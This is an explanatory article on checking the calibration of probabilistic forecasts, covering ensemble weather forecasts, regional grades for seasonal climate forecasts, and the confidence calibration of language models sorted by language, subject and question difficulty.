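Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, avoid the problem by treating the observation as one more member and sorting forecasts by the mean of all the members and the observation. In the example, on days when the average of the forecast and the real temperature is high, each is equally likely to be the warmer one, so the histogram stays flat. This is an exception to the rule, since the observation is unknown when the forecast is issued. But with 50 members, the observation makes up only 1/51 of the mean, so the forecast almost determines the stratum.

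### Tests that allow for dependent days

They also account for the dependence between successive days, which was a problem in the rain studies too. Five-day forecasts for Monday and Tuesday can share an error because both went out before Monday's weather was known. A five-day forecast for the following Saturday went out when Monday's weather was known, so if the ensemble is reliable, ranks five or more days apart are uncorrelated. The test estimates the correlations at shorter gaps from the data and sets the rest to zero.

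Fifty members and three strata give 153 histogram bars and over 11,000 covariances to estimate. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue therefore reduce each histogram to two numbers, one for its slope and one for its U shape. They tested ECMWF temperature forecasts five days ahead at six European stations, using about 360 days from four winters. The p-value is the probability that a reliable ensemble would, by chance, deviate from flatness at least as much as the tested ensemble did.

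| Station | p-value, all days | p-value, three strata | Sorted by | What the strata suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salla, Finland | 0.011 | 0.0007 | Temperature | Too warm, but only in cold conditions |
| Sankt Peter-Ording, Germany | 0.070 | 0.11 | Temperature | No clear fault |
| Cork, Ireland | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | Temperature | Too much spread, mainly in warm conditions |
| Beauvais, France | 0.23 | 0.011 | Temperature | Opposite biases in cold and warm conditions |
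| Slatina, Romania | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | Wind | Too cold in light wind, slightly too warm otherwise |
| Monte Real, Portugal | 0.0005 | 0.006 | Wind | Too cold in all conditions |

(The paper's conclusions describe the fault at Cork as too little spread, but its histogram and its discussion of the station indicate too much.)

The Beauvais ensemble passed the test on all days but failed one of its two sorted tests, which is moderate evidence that it is reliable on average but not in every weather pattern. It passed the other test, which sorted the same forecasts by wind, with a p-value of 0.15. Only Beauvais and Sankt Peter-Ording had passed on all days, and each had two sorted tests, so there were four chances to find a hidden fault. If the forecasts were reliable, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.011 about 4% of the time. The test is also approximate with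 so few days, because the covariances could be off by about 25% by a pessimistic estimate.

At Slatina the pooled test did find a fault, but the pooled histogram was U-shaped, which wrongly suggested that the ensemble had too little spread. The strata suggest that the forecasts were too cold in light wind and slightly too warm in stronger wind. Together, these biases put too many observations at both ends of the histogram. Increasing the spread would have left both biases in place.

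For probability forecasts, Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, has a test that needs no bins. Write f for each forecast probability and y for its outcome, coded 0 or 1. The analyst adds up the differences y − f over all forecasts with probabilities up to some value z, and finds the z at which the total is furthest from zero:

τ = maxᵤ |Σ (y − f), over forecasts with f ≤ z| / √(Σ f(1 − f)), with the maximum taken over z

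The sum under the square root covers all the forecasts. For a reliable forecaster and a large sample, τ exceeds 2.24 only 5% of the time. This holds even if wet days come in runs, provided that each forecast is for one step ahead and makes full use of the earlier outcomes, because the differences y − f are then uncorrelated even though the weather is correlated from day to day. Dependence between days is therefore less of a problem for next-day rain forecasts at one station than for five-day forecasts. The test does not account for the dependence between stations when one storm wets many of them at once.

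### Checks that a faulty ensemble can pass

In December 2025 two researchers at Canada's weather service challenged the way meteorologists use spread and rank. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, start from three conditions. Over the whole record, the members must have the same mean as the real weather and the same variance, and they must be as strongly correlated with the real weather as with one another. The comparison of spread with error combines all three in one number. Its expected value, after the correction for ensemble size, is

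spread² − error² = −(difference in means)² + (difference in variances) − 2 × (difference in covariances)

Here each difference is the members' value minus the value for the real weather. For the covariances, it is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the real weather. Every term is zero if the ensemble is reliable, but the terms of an unreliable ensemble can also cancel to give a total of zero, even after the bias in the mean is removed.

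Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each, for weather with a variance of 1. The table gives the corresponding values for a very large ensemble, calculated from their settings. The last column shows the average forecast chance of an event that happens 5% of the time.

| Simulated ensemble | Variance of each member | Spread² | Error² | Average forecast of a 5% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
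| Reliable | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Members vary too little, errors cancel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Members vary too much, errors cancel | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Members vary too much, errors do not cancel | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 21% |
| The same ensemble after adding spread | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |

In the second and third rows, the ensemble's spread equals its error and the rank histogram is flat, but the forecast probability of an extreme event is far from correct. A reliability diagram for that event shows this problem.

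The fourth row shows how a correct measurement can lead to the wrong repair. The right repair is to halve every member's departure from the long-term mean, which *reduces* the spread and produces the reliable ensemble in the first row, with a tenth of the squared error. But because the spread is smaller than the error and the rank histogram is U-shaped, the usual response would be to add spread. Adding random noise makes the spread match the error, as in the last row, but leaves the error at 1.0.

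Dirkson and Buehner found such cancellation in the Canadian centre's 20-member ensemble forecasts of temperature five days ahead in the southeastern United States. The reliability budget there was close to zero, and the rank histogram was nearly flat once they had removed the mean bias. Yet the forecasts gave too high a chance of temperatures in the top 5%. The result covers one region over two months of summer, so it does not show how common the problem is.

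The criticism weakens the evidence that ECMWF's ensemble is reliable on average more than the evidence that it is unreliable in some weather patterns. Spread and error still match over the year, but that does not establish average reliability. Rodwell had expressed a similar reservation in 2018, when he called the right spread necessary for reliability, "if not sufficient". The pass at Sankt Peter-Ording is weaker evidence for the same reason.

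A reliable ensemble would produce these failures only by chance, so they still count as evidence against reliability. If the estimates of observation error are right, the large residual in the trough cases means that the ensemble was unreliable in that pattern. Adding spread alone may not be the right repair for ECMWF to make. Rodwell found signs that the model put the heat from thunderstorms too low in the atmosphere, a systematic error that more random variation would not correct. Choosing a repair would require the members' variance and correlations within the 54 cases.

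Findings of too much spread are safer to interpret. In Dirkson and Buehner's calculations, whenever an unbiased ensemble's spread exceeded its error, the correct repair reduced the spread, though it sometimes had to change the ensemble mean too. This supports the usual interpretation of the results at Cork and under clear skies, as long as the assumed observation errors are right. The rain studies are unaffected because they compared forecast probabilities directly with observed frequencies.

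Dirkson and Buehner also cite earlier work in which a flat rank histogram hid excess variance that became obvious as soon as the forecasts were sorted by how extreme the ensemble mean was. They instead report the differences in mean, variance and correlation separately for each place and lead time, so that one kind of error can't hide another. But each figure is still an average over the whole period, and the method assumes that the differences stay constant over time. An ensemble that is too warm in light wind and too cold in strong wind could therefore show no difference in the mean.

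## Seasonal climate forecasts, graded region by region

Weather centres also use ensembles to forecast whole seasons. Slow changes in the ocean, especially El Niño in the tropical Pacific, can make a mild or wet winter more likely, although nobody can predict in November the weather on a given day in February.

A seasonal forecast gives these odds relative to past years. The forecaster takes a base period, often 30 years, and divides its winters at each place into thirds, from coldest to warmest. The forecast gives the chance that the coming winter will fall in each third, usually estimated from the share of ensemble members that fall there. A forecaster with no information would give each third a one-in-three chance at every place, as in one of Hamill and Juras's remedies for false skill.

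Whether a season counts as warm depends on the base period it is compared with. The World Meteorological Organization's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for September-October-November 2025* uses 1993–2009, while the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University uses 1991–2020 for its seasonal forecasts. Because the climate is warming, the same autumn can be warm compared with the earlier period but normal compared with the later one. Forecasters can also fail to allow for the warming. Wilks found that US outlooks for 1995–98 gave each third a chance of about one in three on average, but those years were warmer and wetter than the base period of 1961–90, so the outlooks were too cold and too dry at every lead time. Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, also found that IRI had given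 too low a chance of warm seasons.

### One winter a year

A centre that forecasts tomorrow's weather can check about 365 forecasts a year. Winter forecasts effectively provide one case a year, as O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*. They compared two decades of winter forecasts from three European centres and saw hints of improvement, but couldn't rule out that the later winters were easier to predict.

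The usual remedy is to run the current model on past years. A centre starts the model from the conditions of, say, 1 November 1981, gives it no later information, and has it forecast the winter. It then does the same for every other year in the set. SEAS5, the current seasonal system at ECMWF, has 36 years of these forecasts, from 1981 to 2016, all made with the same version of the model.

Forecasters also need the reruns to correct for drift, because a seasonal model moves toward its own climate as it runs. ECMWF's *Seasonal forecasts and the Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S)* gives an example in which the model becomes steadily too cold over the months. Without a correction, every ensemble member would predict a cold season, so the centre compares each member with the model's reruns of past seasons instead of the observed seasons.

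Even so, 30 reruns cover only 30 winters, and some periods are easier to predict than others. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* used reruns for 1900 to 2010 and found that skill in predicting the winter pressure pattern over the North Atlantic varied over the decades. Longer sets also take a lot of computing. Stockdale (2025) notes in *Seasonal forecasting* that ECMWF makes far more reruns than live forecasts, so doubling the live ensemble adds relatively little computing.

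### From a reliability line to a grade

Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, graded forecasts from System 4, the ECMWF system before SEAS5, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scale came from a question in a UK government report about how good seasonal forecasts were. They used 51-member reruns for 1981 to 2010, starting in May for the summer (June to August) and in November for the winter (December to February). They divided the world's land into 21 regions and tested forecasts of cold, warm, dry and wet seasons in each. Across the two seasons, this gave 84 grades for temperature and 84 for rain.

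For each grade they drew a reliability diagram and fitted a straight line to its points, giving more weight to points with more forecasts. Because they set the thirds separately for the model and the observations, the line passes through one third on both axes. Only its slope b can vary:

observed frequency = 1/3 + b(f − 1/3)

Here f is the forecast probability. A slope of 1 means the forecasts are calibrated. With a slope of 0.5, events forecast at 60% happen 47% of the time, so the forecasts are overconfident. A slope of 0 means the forecast carries no information, and a negative slope means events happen less often as their forecast probability rises.

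A slope of 0.5 is also where the forecasts start to beat a constant forecast of one third. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, a forecast f on this line, with slope b, adds (1 − b)²(f − 1/3)² to the calibration error and b²(f − 1/3)² to the resolution. The resolution term is larger when b is above 0.5.

Weisheimer and Palmer then estimated how uncertain the slope was. They drew 1,000 random samples from the reruns, with replacement, fitted a line to each, and took the range that held the middle 75% of the slopes. The grade depends on this range:

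| Grade | Description | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Range is above 0.5 and includes 1 |
| 4 | Still very useful | Range is above 0.5 but does not include 1 |
| 3 | Marginally useful | Range is above 0 but extends below 0.5 |
| 2 | Not useful | Range includes 0 |
| 1 | Dangerously useless | Slope is negative |

The grades therefore measure more than calibration. A constant forecast of one third would never mislead users but might not help them, and Weisheimer and Palmer would give it only a 2.

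### Good grades for temperature and mixed ones for rain

The most common grade for temperature was 4. Only one of the 84 temperature grades was below 3, a 2 for cold winters in northern Asia. The Sahara got a 5 for cold and warm summers and for cold and warm winters. The most common grade for rain was 3, but the second most common was 5. Central America, northern South America and southeast Asia did consistently well for rain, while parts of North America were among the regions that got a 1.

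Europe shows how much a grade can change within one region:

| Event | Northern Europe | Southern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Cold winter | 3 | 3 |
| Warm winter | 3 | 3 |
| Cold summer | 5 | 4 |
| Warm summer | 3 | 4 |
| Dry winter | 2 | 3 |
| Wet winter | 3 | 3 |
| Dry summer | 1 | 2 |

In northern Europe, the same model runs for the same summers scored 5 for forecasts of cold conditions and 1 for forecasts of dry conditions. A farmer there who knew only that the system was reliable in summer could have trusted its rain forecasts and chosen the wrong crop.

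The evidence that these forecasts are worse than useless is weaker than the label suggests. If a region's forecasts carry no information, the whole 75% range will still fall below zero about one time in eight, and the slope will be negative about half the time. Among 84 grades for rain, a few negative slopes could easily be due to chance. The practical advice for both a 1 and a 2 is to ignore the forecast, and whether the slope is really negative matters only to someone who plans to bet against it.

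Even if a region's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a 75% range will miss the true slope of 1 by chance about a quarter of the time, and the region will then not get the top grade of 5.

### More grid points but few more cases

Thirty winters at one grid point are too few for a reliability diagram, so analysts count every grid point in a region as a separate case, which gives 12,000 cases for a region with 400 grid points. But neighbouring points tend to have the same weather, as the rain stations did, so most of these cases add little new information. Wilks, for example, had forecasts for 102 areas of the United States, but noted that a forecast map typically had three or fewer major features.

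A standard formula shows how little the extra points add. If there are m grid points and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, each winter is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 400 points and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.3 cases. Doubling the number of points hardly changes the answer, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. The 12,000 cases are therefore worth about 100. If the analyst spreads them evenly over five probability bins, each bin has the equivalent of 20 independent cases, and an observed frequency near one third will typically miss by 10 points. This is a good reason to fit one line instead of interpreting each point.

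Dividing the data by place removes fewer independent cases than dividing it by time. Half a region still has data for every winter, and few of the grid points removed were independent. If the correlation between the remaining points, which are closer together, is 0.5, the half has about 60 independent cases, compared with 100 for the whole region. But keeping only ten El Niño winters out of 30 removes two thirds of the independent cases, however many grid points there are.

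A narrower stratum widens the range of slopes, with an odd effect on the grade. The table shows a fitted slope of 0.8 with fewer and fewer independent cases:

| Independent cases | Standard error of slope | 75% range | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 4 |
| One quarter | 0.2 | 0.57 to 1.03 | 5 |
| One sixteenth | 0.4 | 0.34 to 1.26 | 3 |
| One sixty-fourth | 0.8 | −0.12 to 1.72 | 2 |

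With a quarter of the data, the forecasts' rating rises from "still very useful" to "perfect", only because there is too little evidence to rule out a slope of 1. A rating of 5 can therefore mean that the forecasts are calibrated or that there are too few cases to tell.

Ensemble size also affects the slope. Suppose the true chance of a warm winter varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a perfect model estimates it by counting ensemble members. Random variation in the count makes the forecasts more extreme than they should be. With 51 members the expected slope is 0.71, and with 25 it is 0.54. Forecasts that use the raw counts are overconfident because the ensemble has too few members, even though the model is perfect. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) covers this flattening of the slope and ways to correct it. A centre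 that uses fewer members for its reruns than for its live forecasts will underestimate how reliable the live ones are.

One way analysts trade detail for sample size is to merge strata that seem alike. Wilks combined the 13 lead times of the seasonal outlooks into three groups with similar scores, and called the grouping somewhat arbitrary. Grouping by score can also make the groups look more distinct than they are, because the scores partly reflect chance.

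Another compromise is to average over the region before checking the forecast. *Reliability of seasonal forecasts* (Langvatn, 2024), a draft assessment of SEAS5 for the EU's Copernicus climate service, draws the diagram for one region both with averaging and with every grid cell counted separately. Averaging gives 72 cases (three summer months in each of 24 years), sorted into five bins, and the line is close to the diagonal. Counting every grid cell allows 26 bins, and the slope is below 1. Both results can be right, because the first is about the region's average temperature and the second is about the temperature in each cell.

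Forecasters could also use the diagram to correct the forecasts region by region, but Weisheimer and Palmer warn that 30 years is a small sample for this and that a correction fitted to past years may fail in new ones. IRI's forecasters made a cruder adjustment, moving most probabilities toward one third, especially at high latitudes. Barnston and colleagues found that the adjusted forecasts were somewhat better calibrated than the model output and about equally skilful.

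### What a reader learns from the label

Several centres publish reliability diagrams for their long-range forecasts, but they don't divide the cases in the same way or give the same details:

| | Met Office | IRI | Japan Meteorological Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | North America | Land within 30° of the equator, or land beyond it | No choice in the menus |
| Season | Not given in the text | All start months together | Each season of each year |
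| Lead time or period | Not given in the text | Lead 1 | Week 1, week 2, weeks 3–4, or 28 days |
| Event | Top fifth for temperature | Each third | Above average, or half a standard deviation above or below it |
| Years | 16 years | 1991–2020 | One season at a time, from 2001 |

The first column describes an illustrative diagram from the *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* page of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, which publishes such diagrams for each region and class of event. In the illustrative diagram, when the forecast chance of a temperature in the top fifth was 65%, such temperatures occurred about 55% of the time. The Met Office suggests using the diagrams to make approximate corrections to its forecast maps.

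A reader could work out the base rate for an unlabeled curve by averaging the observed frequencies, weighted by the histogram of forecasts. That would distinguish an event defined as the top fifth from one defined as the top third, but not warm from cold or North America from Europe, so the reader could apply the correction to the wrong forecasts. The reader also couldn't tell that the curve is based on only 16 years, because the histogram gives the share of forecasts at each probability, and pooling all the grid points makes it smooth however few years there are.

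IRI pooled all start months in the diagrams on its *Seasonal Climate Hindcast Verifications* page. Of the details IRI gives, this would be the hardest to guess, because a curve for one season can look exactly like a curve for the whole year. Someone planning for winter in Canada might use the extratropical curve as a guide, although it also covers summer in Canada and every season in Argentina. IRI also gives the base period, names the five models it combined, and states that it had calibrated their output. A reader who didn't know about the calibration could credit the models with reliability that came from it.

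*Reliability diagrams for each season*, from Japan's weather agency (JMA), covers forecasts up to a month ahead, not for whole seasons. It separates the cases most finely, with three events, four forecast periods, three weather variables and 101 seasons from spring 2001 to spring 2026, or 3,636 combinations. But a season has only 13 weeks, so each diagram reflects the weather of a few months. Without the year, a reader could mistake the curve for autumn 2025 for a description of autumn forecasts in general.

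*Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, part of ECMWF's user guide, gives example diagrams, with advice, for seasonal forecasts that start in July and cover the fourth to sixth months. Temperature forecasts for the tropics are slightly overconfident. In the diagram for Europe, high probabilities are so rare that the curve is noisy. ECMWF describes the rain forecasts for Europe as "not reliable at all" and advises against using them except in unusual circumstances. A user who saw only a diagram for the tropics would have no reason to expect this.

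A region's label can also be wrong. Langvatn's draft gives northern Europe a 5 for warm summers, but that score seems to belong to northeastern South America. The published code selects each region by its number in one standard list but prints the name that has this number in an older list. Number 11 is northeastern South America in the first list and northern Europe in the older one. Readers could not detect the mistake from the diagram alone.

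### Newer grades

The grades from 2014 describe a system that ECMWF no longer uses. Manzanas and colleagues regraded temperature and rain for SEAS5 in 2022. In the most recent assessment, *On the reliability of seasonal snow forecasts* (2026), Vorobeva, Orsolini and colleagues graded ECMWF reruns from an updated version of SEAS5 for the winters from 1993 to 2022, in eight northern regions. They checked them against two records of the snow's water content, ERA5-Land and Snow-CCI. ERA5-Land is a computer simulation of the land surface driven by reconstructed past weather, and Snow-CCI combines satellite measurements with snow depths from weather stations.

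| Event | Grades using ERA5-Land | Grades using Snow-CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter with little snow | One 5, five 4s, two 3s | Eight 3s |
| Winter with much snow | Two 5s, five 4s, one 3 | One 4, seven 3s |

Northern Europe got a 3 every time, but the grades for the Canadian region depended heavily on which record was used. The two records agreed on whether a winter was in the relevant third only 70% to 80% of the time, compared with the 56% expected of two unrelated records. If one record were exactly right and the other's errors were unrelated to the forecasts, agreement of 75% would reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.44, which alone could turn a 5 into a 3.

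It is unclear which grades are closer to the truth. Satellites measure deep snow poorly, which would make the forecasts look worse than they are. But the reruns started from the same reconstruction of past weather that drives ERA5-Land, which could make them look better than they are. Vorobeva and colleagues therefore say that their results depend on this shared origin and are not a standalone measure of reliability.

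Dividing past years into thirds gives every place the same base rate only if the outcome varies from year to year. Around Tibet, the records show no snow in any winter at some grid points, though the model predicted some. With every winter the same, those points had no top third, so their base rate was zero and the fitted line no longer passed through one third.

The grading rule has also changed. Vorobeva and colleagues use a 90% range of slopes instead of a 75% range. Langvatn's code gives a 4 whenever the fitted slope is at least 0.5, even if the range extends below 0.5. A slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2 would get a 5 from Weisheimer and Palmer, a 4 from Langvatn and a 3 from Vorobeva and colleagues, so the snow grades are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for temperature and rain.

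The method has also spread to shorter forecasts. *SEWAA Forecasts of East African Rainfall*, from ICPAC, the region's climate centre, grades rain forecasts by lead time in days and by amount of rain, using 2021, 2023 and 2024 as test years. It leaves a blank where nobody has calculated a grade, so a reader can't mistake a missing result for a good one.

O'Reilly and colleagues compared the skill, but not the calibration, of successive forecast systems at ECMWF, the Met Office and Météo-France, using reruns of the same years with equal numbers of ensemble members. Skill had clearly improved in the tropics, and in winter over the North Pacific and North America. Over Eurasia the gains were patchy or absent, so users there have less reason to assume that a poor grade from 2014 is out of date.

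ECMWF is preparing a successor to SEAS5, called SEAS6. Its live forecasts will have 101 members, and its reruns will have larger ensembles and cover more years than those of SEAS5. *Implementation of SEAS6* (Stockdale, 2026) gives a provisional timetable in which the reruns start in the third quarter of 2026 and the live forecasts run alongside SEAS5 from the fourth. Once the reruns are complete, analysts will be able to grade SEAS6 region by region before it has made live forecasts for many winters.

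## Language model confidence, sorted by language and kind of question

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its confidence in an answer is the probability that the model, or a method applied to it, assigns to that answer being correct. We can check these probabilities the way we check rain forecasts, by counting how often the answers are correct instead of how often it rains.

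In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Researchers have since sorted such results by language, subject and difficulty, which often reveals large calibration errors but sometimes makes very little difference to the results.

### How to get a probability from a language model

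A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and use the highest as the model's confidence. For other questions, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True".

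One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, took 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. In some of their tests, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, instead use a probe, a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct.

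In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities for three models. Calibration errors were similar, though often slightly smaller for the stated percentages. Token probabilities are hard to interpret when the model has reasoned in writing first. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the next token is almost certain to be C, however doubtful the reasoning was. Stated percentages are coarse, and on one set of questions chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies.

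Measuring calibration also requires grading the answers. For multiple-choice questions, this only takes comparing letters. For short answers, a program can look for a match in a list of accepted answers, a second language model can judge the meaning, or people can do the grading. If a strict grader rejects one in 20 correct answers, answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence will seem to be right only 76% of the time. Similarly, a gauge that misses light snow makes a good forecast seem to predict precipitation too often.

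When Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly, they grade only its most common answer, which can make the model look underconfident. For example, if a model answers every question correctly in 60% of its attempts and its other attempts give many different wrong answers, its confidence is 60% but its most common answer is always right. They found this pattern when models worked through school maths problems step by step.

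Most of these studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. If the pool and the strata all use the same bins, the pool's ECE can't be higher than the weighted average over the strata, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Small strata also have a high ECE by chance. A perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of 3 or 4 percentage points with 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten bins, and about 10 points with 100 questions. A higher ECE after sorting therefore doesn't by itself show that pooling hid a fault.

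### A set of questions inside the definition

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration formally. Write c for the confidence in an answer, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if

E[y − c | c] = 0, for questions drawn from a distribution D.

They note that the definition "depends crucially" on D, the reference population. The average has no meaning without it. In their experiments, D is one of four question sets: school maths, mostly competition-level maths, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard. Each set's result is therefore a separate claim.

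The researchers ran over 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated on each of the four question sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. But many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on both maths sets, even for base models.

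Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training to predict text penalises any miscalibration that a model could easily correct. A model can correct it easily if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is usually possible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. The argument applies to a question set only if training has removed the easily corrected miscalibration on that set in particular. They assume that it has, and consider this plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. There is less reason to expect calibration on rare kinds of questions, and the theory does not cover the instruction-trained models that most people use.

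### English and other languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families in over 100 languages. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions that people, not machines, had translated: MMMLU, which covers many academic subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The confidence was the token probability of the chosen option. These are the ECEs on MMMLU, in percentage points:

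| Model family | English | Average of 14 other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | +18.5 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | +17.1 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | +10.3 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | +6.6 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | +1.6 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | −1.4 |

With about 1,000 questions per language, LLaMA3's calibration error of 4.6 in English is barely more than a calibrated model would get by chance. Testing it only in English would therefore suggest that it is calibrated, which is badly wrong for most of the other languages. For Qwen3 and Olmo3, calibration differs little between English and the rest, though Olmo3 is poorly calibrated throughout. Zhou and colleagues link the size of the gap between English and the other languages to the languages in the training text. The gap was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5,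 which was trained on 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on 119. Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

A model can have a low ECE in a language without being useful in it. After English, LLaMA3 had its lowest ECE in Yoruba, at 8.2 points, but it answered only 27% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. LLaMA3 in Yoruba resembles the forecaster who always gives the base rate.

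The average over other languages also hides differences. Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as underconfident outside English, but in Chinese its accuracy was 23% and its ECE was 42 points. Underconfidence can account for at most 23 of those points, because confidence can't go below zero, so the rest must be overconfidence. The Brier score the paper gives for Chinese, 0.196, is also hard to reconcile with these figures. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the score should be at least about 0.35. The paper may define the score differently.

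To reduce the errors, Zhou and colleagues looked inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in LLaMA3, and researchers normally take its probabilities from the last one. For most languages other than English, somewhat earlier layers gave better-calibrated probabilities. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training centred on English has shaped the last layer. Their method, LACE, finds the layers that beat the last one in each language and averages their probabilities. An optional second step relabels the results with observed frequencies, separately for each language. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points:

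| Method | LLaMA3, MMMLU | Aya, MMMLU | LLaMA3, Belebele | Aya, Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 24.4 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| Last layer, one relabelling for all languages | 20.2 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| LACE, relabelled by language | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

A single relabelling helped Aya a lot because Aya was overconfident in every language. It did little for LLaMA3 on MMMLU, where the errors differ between languages. The table doesn't show how much of the last row's gain comes from the choice of layers, because only LACE has a separate relabelling for each language. The choice of layers does seem to matter for LLaMA3, since it also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which relabelling cannot do.

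LACE requires the language of each question and a set of graded questions in every language. On open-ended maths problems, it halved LLaMA3's average ECE outside English, from 38 to 19 points, but raised it in English from 15 to 18. The gap between languages also depends on how one obtains the confidence. On the same kind of problems, LLaMA3's ECE was 19 points in English and 43 in other languages with the average token probability, but 11 and 13 with the true-or-false question.

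Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, separated the language of a question from its content. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two much more capable models, answered trivia questions in English and the same questions in Marathi, a language of western India. They also answered 201 questions that native speakers had written from local Marathi news. Each model stated a percentage before answering and another afterwards. The ECEs, in percentage points, were:

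| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 20.5 | 18.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Local Marathi questions | 42.1 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 25.5 |

Translation changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 5 points, and the same was true for maths and logic questions. Questions about local content raised it by 9 to 31 points compared with English trivia. With 201 questions, a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 7 points by chance, so chance can't explain the high values.

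A test that only translates English questions would therefore have missed most of the problem for a Marathi speaker who asks about local events. Kale cautions that locality may not be the only cause, because the local questions differ in other ways too. For example, people graded the local answers on a scale from 0 to 1, while a program matched the trivia answers against a list. The small effect of translation doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, since Kale tested one language, newer models and stated percentages.

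### Subject and difficulty

Kale's English results also vary by kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence after answering had an ECE of 8 points on trivia, 11 on maths and 47 on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4's had an ECE of 19, 32 and 29. Part of the error on puzzles may come from the test, which cut every reply off at 450 tokens and so could make a model get a question wrong that it would have got right with more room to reason.

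Kale also examined 200 wrong answers and found that confidence before answering was highest, at 84%, where the model had made up facts. Looking only at wrong answers means sorting by outcome, which is as misleading for models as it is for weather forecasts. High confidence in wrong answers is therefore not evidence of miscalibration by itself.

Grouping questions by difficulty can cause the same problem if the analyst measures difficulty by how many answers were wrong. Michael and colleagues avoided this with the LifeEval test. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the true probability, so the analyst can tell how hard a question is before seeing an answer.

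One study tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on LifeEval and five other question sets. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident in logical reasoning but underconfident on science questions and reading passages, apart from one small model. On LifeEval, the models gave their answers an average 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 10%. They gave an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

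The models differed widely in how much they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much a model's overconfidence rises with each point drop in the best achievable chance of success. A model that ignores difficulty scores 1, and one that adjusts fully scores 0. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, and the six chat models averaged 0.73. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. Sorting by difficulty therefore reveals much more about Claude Haiku 3 than about DeepSeek-R1.

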